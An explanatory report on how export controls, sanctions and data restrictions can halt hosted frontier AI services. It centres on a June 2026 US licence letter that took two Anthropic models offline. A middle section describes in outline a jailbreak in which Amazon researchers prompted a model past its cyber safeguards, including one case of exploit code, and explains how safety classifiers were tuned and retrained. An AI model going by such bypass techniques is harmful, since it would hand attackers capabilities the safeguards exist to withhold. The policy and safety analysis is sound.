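# How Frontier AI Deployments Withstand Sudden Export Controls, Sanctions and Data Restrictions

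## What an AI service depends on and which governments can stop it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most people use one as a hosted model. They type a request into an app, or their own software sends it through an application programming interface (API), and chips in a data centre compute the answer and send it back. Engineers call this computation inference, to distinguish it from training, which produces the model. The model itself is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. A hosted model's file stays on the provider's servers, whereas anyone may download and run an open-weight model.

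Three bodies of law can interrupt an AI service. Export controls require a supplier to get a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to certain places or people. Sanctions forbid dealings with named persons, companies or countries. Data restrictions limit where information about people may go. Legislators wrote most of these laws with machine tools, bank accounts and customer files in mind, and no government had applied export controls to a running model until 12 June 2026. That day the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, and the company disabled both for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that ordinary continuity planning had missed this risk because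 it deals with providers that fail, whereas Anthropic was working normally but could not lawfully continue the service.

### Eight layers, five legal hooks

A government can give orders only where its law has some connection to the person or thing concerned. Nearly all orders affecting AI rely on one or more of five connections: territory, the US origin of a technology, a person's nationality, a company's headquarters or ownership, and the currency of a payment.

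Chips are the bottom layer of an AI service. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs many of the chips that run frontier models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, largely with Dutch, Japanese and American machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands can stop exports from their own territory. The United States can also block the sale of a chip that has never been in America, because American technology was used to make it. An export ban does not stop chips that are already running, so it affects a provider slowly, as the provider needs replacements or wants to grow.

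The government of the country where a data centre stands has the most direct control over it, since it can cut the power or seize the servers. The United States also has power over the hardware, because its rules cover exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "transfers (in-country)", meaning a change of user or use inside one country. A controlled chip in Malaysia therefore stays under US law after delivery. In November 2026, the US government used this authority to restrict data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

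A cloud operator, the company that runs the servers and rents them out, answers mainly to the government of the country where it has its headquarters. An operator based in Seattle must obey US orders about its machines in Dublin. Control at this layer is very concentrated. Okhodjaev, who writes about Central Asia's dependence on foreign AI, cites a Federal Reserve comparison in which the US controls about 74 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity, China 14 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent. The underlying dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so each share could be off by several points, but the US would still control most of the capacity.

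Model weights are easier to move than chips and much harder to get back. Sending them to a server abroad is an export if US export law covers them, though it may not need a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, no longer has a standing category for weights, but it can still impose a licence requirement on an individual company by letter.

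The law is unsettled on whether remote use of an AI model counts as an export. A user in Paris who sends a question gets text back, but no chips or weights move. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress when the June 2026 order treated API access as an export anyway, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Providers also set their own limits on where their services can be used. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it serves, which omits Russia and Belarus, and warns that it may suspend accounts that connect from elsewhere. Okhodjaev distinguishes such lists from government orders because they are commercial terms, written partly with sanctions law in mind, that a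 company can change without any official act.

The remaining three layers are staff, user data and payment. Staff nationality matters because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco as sending it to the engineer's home country. User data falls largely under the law of the place where the user lives, and a European data-protection authority can order a provider to stop sending personal data abroad. The currency of payment matters because banks in New York clear most international dollar payments. A customer whom no US bank may serve will therefore struggle to pay for an API, even if the service is otherwise lawful.

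### The American instruments

Some of the instruments below are acts in which an official names a party or writes to a company, with effect that day. Others are standing rules that determine how far such an act extends. A company that watches only for new acts can miss how much the standing rules already cover.

The Entity List is a public list, kept by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), of foreign parties to whom nobody may supply specified US-controlled items without a licence. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials can list a party only if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted, or may well act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. They cannot list a US person. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury where appropriate,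 generally decides. The licence requirement applies to everyone who handles the items, in any country. A listed party can ask in writing to be removed, and BIS treats its written reply as the agency's final decision.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list a party without warning, because Congress exempted export-control rules from the usual duties to give notice, take comments and delay the effective date. BIS invoked that exemption in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which also put off until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend listings to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. For now, a subsidiary that BIS has not listed can often buy what its listed parent cannot.

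BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter specifies the items or activities covered, how BIS will review applications and how to apply. In its guidance to industry, BIS (2024) warns that breaching a letter carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as breaching any other licence requirement. If the concern is a suspect customer, the Entity List regulation allows officials to give notice orally, provided they confirm it in writing within two working days. The government does not publish these letters, and they often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) recounts that companies received letters about chips in 2022 before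 the general rule followed on 7 October.

The foreign direct product rule is a standing rule. It brings an item made wholly outside the United States under US export law if the item passes two tests, both in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*:

1. *Production.* The item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it comes out of a plant in which some essential equipment, testing equipment included, is itself such a product.
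2. *Destination or user.* The item is going to a place, or to a party, that the rule covers. Several versions of the rule, including the one for advanced chips, also require that the supplier knows this or has reason to.

An AI chip that TSMC etches in Taiwan with an American-designed machine meets the production test. Under the November 2024 text, it also met the destination test if it was going to China, or to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, had its headquarters in China. BIS later extended the destination test for advanced chips to the whole world, and Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule keeps that scope. If a chip meets both tests, the seller has to check the US licence rules for that destination, user and use to see whether the sale needs a licence.

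Under the deemed export rule in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that machines run. Permanent US residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. The definition of "release", reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, is narrow and covers inspection that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. Letting an engineer read the training code is clearly a release. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter sees no code or weights, so calling that an export requires a further argument, such as that the answers themselves amount to controlled technology.

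The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose blocking sanctions on a party by naming it, and US persons must then freeze its property and stop dealing with it. The ban covers services, so nobody has to decide whether an answer from a server is an export. OFAC gives no warning, because a party with a day's notice would move its money. The block also covers any company at least half owned by blocked parties, even if OFAC has not named it. Foreigners can also break the rules by routing a dollar payment through a US bank that is not allowed to handle it. A blocked party can petition for removal or sue, and OFAC sometimes issues a general licence that gives the party's business partners a few weeks to wind down their dealings with it.

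Companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies cannot get US defence contracts but may still do business in the United States, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026). In June 2026 the list grew to 188 entities, among them Alibaba and Baidu, both large AI developers. The main risks of being listed are damage to a company's reputation and harsher measures later.

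### Chinese and European counterparts

China keeps two lists that resemble the American ones. In April 2025 it put 11 US entities on its unreliable entity list, which bars them from trading with China and making new investments there. Chinese companies may apply to deal with them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). That month it also put 16 US entities on an export control list, which bans selling them dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) without a licence from the commerce ministry. Beijing has suspended both sets of measures as part of its trade talks with Washington. In November 2026 it renewed the suspensions for only two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports for the export list. The restrictions on American suppliers on either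 list could therefore return in January. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Beijing could restrict its own developers' future models, which many countries count on as insurance against Washington.

The European Union's closest match to a Treasury block is a Council regulation that freezes a party's assets and forbids anyone in the Union to make funds or economic resources available to it. All member states must agree to the listing, which takes effect on publication in the Official Journal or soon after, and the listed party can challenge it before the EU's General Court. The EU also has a version of the "is informed" letter. Under its dual-use regulation, a national authority can tell an exporter that an item on no control list needs a licence because of its likely military use. That power covers only goods, software and technology leaving the Union, so it is of little help to a European government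 worried about a service coming in.

### How abrupt each instrument is

An order is more abrupt when it comes without notice, covers many users or suppliers at once, rests on no published criteria, and leaves no time to wind down and nowhere to appeal. The table compares the instruments on these four properties.

| Instrument | Notice | Breadth | Published criteria | Appeal or wind-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
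| Entity List | None needed; public when it takes effect | One party, all suppliers worldwide | Yes, broad | Written request to BIS; goods in transit often get a grace period |
| "Is informed" letter | None; private, sometimes oral | One supplier, but as many customers as the letter covers | General grounds only | Licence application; no set wind-down |
| Foreign direct product rule | Standing rule | Foreign-made items worldwide | Yes, detailed | Licence application |
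| Deemed export rule | Standing rule | Foreign staff and visitors | Yes | Licence application |
| Treasury blocking | None | One party and companies it half owns | Yes, broad | Petition or lawsuit; wind-down licence if OFAC grants one |
| Pentagon list | None needed | Defence contracts | Yes, set by Congress | Lawsuit |
| Chinese lists | None needed | Named foreign firms | Yes, broad | Permission for single deals |
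| EU asset freeze | None | One party, everyone in the EU | Yes, in each regulation | General Court; wind-down if the Council provides one |

Of the measures in the table, the letter is the most abrupt and its scope is the least predictable. For years BIS used letters for particular chips and particular Chinese buyers. The June 2026 letter covered every foreign national, a scope that Just Security calls unprecedented.

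Officials have a reason to give little notice. If a government announces a chip ban three months ahead, buyers will stockpile chips, and advance warning of restrictions on model weights gives someone time to copy the weights. This justifies short notice, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping the criteria secret, since a company that knows what triggers an order can try to avoid triggering it. Okhodjaev makes a similar point about the chip rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The rule was unequal, but governments in the middle tier could read it and argue against it, which they cannot do with Washington's case-by-case decisions.

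### A request from Berlin

Suppose a logistics company in Berlin sends a request to a model. The developer is in San Francisco, the weights sit on an American cloud operator's servers near Dublin, and the bill comes in dollars. These authorities could stop the answer from coming back:

- *The US Commerce Department, by a letter to the developer.* This takes hours. In June 2026 the letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company announced the shutdown the same day. Whether the law allows it is in dispute, and a customer has sued on the ground that the department exceeded its powers. A developer that faces criminal penalties will usually obey first and leave the argument to the courts.
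- *The Commerce Department, through the chips.* If the Berlin company has a Chinese parent, the November 2026 rule may apply to the Irish site. That route is slower: data centres that already served such customers on a large scale got 90 days to obtain a licence.
- *The Commerce Department, by putting the Berlin company on the Entity List.* The listing bites on publication and cuts the company off from controlled chips and software. It might not end its use of the API, because on BIS's older advice an answer from a server is not an export.
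- *The US Treasury, by blocking the Berlin company or its majority owner.* The developer and the cloud operator must both stop at once. European customers often sign with an Irish subsidiary, which many sanctions programmes do not bind directly. The American parent may not assist the subsidiary with a blocked customer, however, and without the parent's model there is nothing to sell.
- *The Council of the EU, by freezing the assets of the Berlin company or of the developer.* Agreement among 27 governments usually takes weeks. Once they publish the regulation, it binds everyone in the Union, the Irish subsidiary included.
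- *The European Commission, under the EU's AI Act.* It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It would normally evaluate the model first, so this is more likely a matter of months.
- *The German economics ministry, under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act.* It can prohibit a single cross-border transaction to avert a danger to security. It can act within days, but the order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation.
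- *Irish authorities, who have the building.* A court order or a search warrant can take servers offline in a day. A data-protection order takes longer.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and China are missing from the list because none of them can stop today's request. They can, however, delay the servers that the Irish site will need next year.

Any authority on the list can halt the service alone, but if the order is American, no European authority can lawfully restore it. The EU has a blocking statute that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. Its annex lists US measures against Cuba and Iran, but not the export regulations behind the June 2026 letter. The Berlin company would have to rely on its contract, and Woodward and Rogoyski found that customers who lost access in June usually had no contractual remedy.

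## The order that took two deployed models offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. By the night of Friday 12 June, Anthropic had switched off both models for all users.

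### The voluntary review that came first

On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models for review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a draft had set the window at 90 days, but industry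 representatives argued that such a long review would slow releases.

Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who sued over the June letter on a customer's behalf, contrasts that disclaimer with what the Commerce Department did ten days later. But the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves each department's existing legal powers, including export controls. The letter therefore went against the executive order's tone but did not breach its text.

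The framework did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out, but Anthropic had already done much of what it would involve. Anthropic said on 12 June that before the launch it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. On 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the government have the power to block a frontier model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

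### The letter of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials. Amazon researchers had got the model to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and officials then held several calls. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main computing suppliers.

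Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company. From then on Anthropic needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

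Press accounts differ on who counted as foreign. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that only US citizens could have kept access. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines a foreign person more narrowly, as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual, such as a refugee. The regulation's definition, in § 772.1, is the same for people and also covers companies and other bodies not organised under US law. A green-card holder could therefore have kept using Fable 5, but a colleague on an H-1B work visa could not.

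The letter covered every destination, and Commerce treated access as an export, so unlike a ban by nationality, it also applied to an American who logged in from Paris.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off users in Paris but not a foreign visa holder in Texas, so the company switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running. A provider that already checked identities might have kept the models available to some users.

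The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that excluding them could delay repairs, since some of the researchers needed to fix the model's safeguards might be foreign. The order also cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told US national security agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system they depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the US government had now made Anthropic switch off a system that America's allies depended on.

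### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic and the administration agree that Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5, but they disagree about how much the jailbreak revealed and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version on X the next day. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak serious enough to allow the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when he refused. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. But a person familiar with the company told Nolan that nobody had told Anthropic of a national security threat beforehand, and that it then had 90 minutes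 to pull the model. The two versions are hard to reconcile fully, though officials could have spent hours on the phone about a jailbreak without calling it a national security threat.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models (S&P Global, 2026).

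Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow from the start. On 12 June it said that it had received only verbal evidence. The technique, as the company understood it, amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. On 30 June, after reviewing Amazon's report, the company said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first statement had not mentioned this. But Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

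Anthropic attributes the bypass to how it sets its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. It deliberately makes them block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak can get some way past them without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got only that far. The company is most worried about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of harmful behaviour, and by 30 June nobody had found one for Fable 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and other experts backed the company in an open letter to Lutnick.

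Anthropic had much to gain from these tests, but they are the most specific evidence either side has made public. They show that this jailbreak gave an attacker little that other models did not already offer. The tests did not cover what a better jailbreak would give, which may have been the real worry, since Fable 5 without its safeguards is essentially Mythos 5. An administration official said the government was not acting against other companies' models because none exceeded the capability level of Mythos. The official was comparing whole models, while Anthropic was comparing what one technique had extracted from them.

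*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests a government could use. The government could ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools (the added-risk test), or treat a sensitive capability as sufficient grounds for control, however common it is (the capability test). Anthropic's defence is strong under the added-risk test but irrelevant under the capability test. Hoefer sees a serious case for each. Controlling what everyone already has is costly for American companies and denies an adversary little, which supports the added-risk test, but nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, which supports the capability test. Hoefer expects agencies to gradually favour the capability test because it is easier to apply, as officials need not keep track of every rival model.

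Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the office Kessler named as the government's assessor, tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, CAISI thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the letter.

Another possible reason, which Albergotti reported from a single anonymous source, is that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear who the group was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls. Lutnick's letter mentions China only as a risk. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern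 could get hold of the models.

Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier that year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter, but Sacks denied any connection. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that a federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. The ruling makes the suspicion easier to understand, but it concerns the Pentagon's measures and does not establish why Commerce acted.

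### The terms on which access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, after which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access under the letter.

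The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. That makes sense for controlling access, because officials could check a list of named organisations but not hundreds of millions of people. Once they trusted an organisation, they also stopped asking about its staff's nationality.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the remainder, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. Fable 5 tells users when it has blocked a request and passes the request to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging work more often than before, so the settlement inconveniences ordinary programmers too.

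Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The letter of 30 June lists three commitments by the company: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a more detailed set of its own:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and will be able to test both before broad release.
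- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more kinds of attack it helps with, the less work it takes to use and the easier it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have given the two sides more definite criteria to argue about on 12 June.

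In his 30 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments bind only Anthropic, so other developers cannot tell from them what would keep their own models online.

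The order still affected other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. The law firm HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review can be with that threat behind it. A company can still legally decline the review, but after June it has to consider the risk of losing its foreign customers, and perhaps all its customers, within hours of a launch.

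### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June letter was lawful only if the models were items covered by export law, giving people access to them was an export, and the licence requirement had a valid legal ground. All three claims can be challenged, and the weakest is that giving access was an export.

Export law covers goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Weights fit these categories fairly well, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and that the letter does not identify the items that the models are supposedly needed to develop, produce or use. BIS did not have to add the models to its control list first, because the regulation behind the letter applies to any item that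 export law covers.

Anthropic might have replied that Fable 5 was already public. Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts software that has been widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a plausible defense. But nobody outside the company had the weights, so Fable 5 was "widely disseminated" only if letting people use a model counts as disseminating it. Arguing this would partly concede that access is a release, which is hard to reconcile with the company's best argument.

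#### Five cases

If Anthropic copied a model's weights to a customer's server in Toronto, it would be sending an item out of the United States, the plainest form of export. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls. But users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would have left the public service running.

If a French engineer in San Francisco opens the weights and studies them, that is probably a deemed export, the release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The studying matters because BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one, so an engineer who has the password but never uses it has received nothing. A defence lawyer might add that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, and that weights resemble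 it because machines run both and people can't easily read either. Even so, Commerce has a fairly strong case that the rule covers employees who work directly on the weights.

Fable 5 might give a user abroad technical instructions that are themselves under export control, such as how to build a type of hacking software that needs an export licence. Rozenshtein argues that such an answer could count as "technology", and the user has clearly received it, so nobody has to show that the model itself moved. But this argument applies only to individual answers that contain controlled instructions. The letter covered all requests, including harmless ones such as a request for a soup recipe, and did not refer to individual answers or name any controlled item they might help to build.

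Under BIS's older advice, an accountant in Paris who uses bookkeeping software on a server in Virginia is receiving a service, not an export. Someone who chats with Fable 5 is in much the same position, since they also send input to a distant machine and get output back. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. It is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes vote for a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. BIS's three advisory opinions are better evidence, since they are the agency's own reading of its rules and were still on its website in June.

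A foreign laboratory could distill Fable 5 by sending it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. This gives Commerce a more serious argument, because the laboratory gains some of the model's abilities without touching the weights. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should make a chatbot's answers a release when it does not make object code one.

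The object code exemption applies only to foreigners inside the United States, a limit on the comparison that the essay does not discuss. A company that sends object code abroad is still exporting it. For users abroad, the better reply is that the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. A few answers are not a copy of the model, and most users do not intend to make one.

#### Commerce's best argument

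The strongest defence of the letter is that the ban was a precaution. Some of Fable 5's answers would be controlled technology, and giving one to a foreign user would be an export. Nobody can tell in advance which prompts will produce such an answer. If the safeguards worked, Anthropic could block only those answers, but Amazon had just shown a way around the safeguards. On this view, only a licence requirement for all foreign access could prevent the exports that Commerce is entitled to prevent.

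Rozenshtein accepts that a blanket ban would need a justification of this sort, and notes that the justification depends on the disputed facts. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique reached only routine defensive work, and the precaution was disproportionate to the danger.

Even if the government's facts are right, the order also has a legal difficulty, because ordinary use of a hosted model was probably not an export under the regulations and BIS guidance in force in June. An American security consultant needs a licence to disclose certain information to a foreign client, but not for every conversation with a foreigner. Commerce would have to explain why a model is different. It could point to scale, since one model holds millions of conversations at once and a single working jailbreak could affect all of them. That is a good reason for Congress to write a new rule, but it does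 not bring conversations that disclose nothing controlled under the existing one.

#### The provisions behind the letter

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One, § 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but they find it unprecedented to use it to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world. Commerce could argue that any account in Paris or Toronto might be a front for a Chinese agency. But that argument would extend a rule about particular countries to every country, and it could be made about almost any online service.

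The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public notice process that they believe the statute requires. Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not need one. Letters under § 744.22 may not need a review, but that does not settle whether the models had properly become an "emerging technology" under the statute.

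The Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been an easy substitute. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the Treasury could more easily have argued that it can control access. But the statute behind most sanctions protects "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that neither regime squarely supports what Commerce did.

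### The Legion lawsuit and the questions in Congress

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers challenged the letter in court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform. It asked the court to vacate the letter and stop the government from enforcing it, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

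Suits like this are difficult to bring because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion's central claim was of this type, and it would have required a judge to decide whether access to a hosted model is an export.

No judge ruled on Legion's suit, because Legion dropped it after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI still face the same threat. The timing also favours the government in any future case. The controls lasted 18 days, which is very little time for a court to reach a final judgment, and officials can remove a plaintiff's main reason to sue by withdrawing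 the letter. American courts sometimes rule on a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too brief to litigate in time, but Legion did not test whether its case qualified.

At Kessler's hearing in July, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy is increasingly made through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases but said more regulation does not mean more national security. On 3 August, five senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and on what authority. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), they also asked how officials will tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an unacceptable capability, and what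 chance a developer will have to respond to the evidence against its model.

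## Rules on where chips stand and who may use them from afar

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to the users of two hosted models by treating their access as an export, a reading of the law that many lawyers doubted. Its rule of 19 November 2026 instead regulates remote use by making the supply of chips to a data centre depend on who will use them. The rule therefore applies whether or not logging in to a distant computer is an export.

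A rule on AI chips can control where a chip is, who owns it or who uses it over a network. Suppose a Malaysian company owns an Nvidia chip in a data centre in Johor and rents it to a developer in Hangzhou, whose engineers log in from China. A ban on chips entering China or belonging to Chinese companies would not cover this arrangement, because the chip stays in Malaysia and its owner is Malaysian. Only a rule on use would, and that is harder to police. Customs officers can inspect shipments and lawyers can trace a company's shareholders, but usually only the operator and the customer know who is logged in to a server.

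### From location towards use

The United States first restricted advanced AI chips by location. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send them anywhere in China, and a year later it kept that requirement and widened the controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The 2023 changes also took ownership into account. Suppliers now needed a licence if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), which include China, Iran and North Korea. This applied wherever the chips would be installed. A Beijing company's suppliers therefore needed a licence to send advanced chips to its own building in Singapore, but the company could rent the same chips there if they were in a building owned by someone else.

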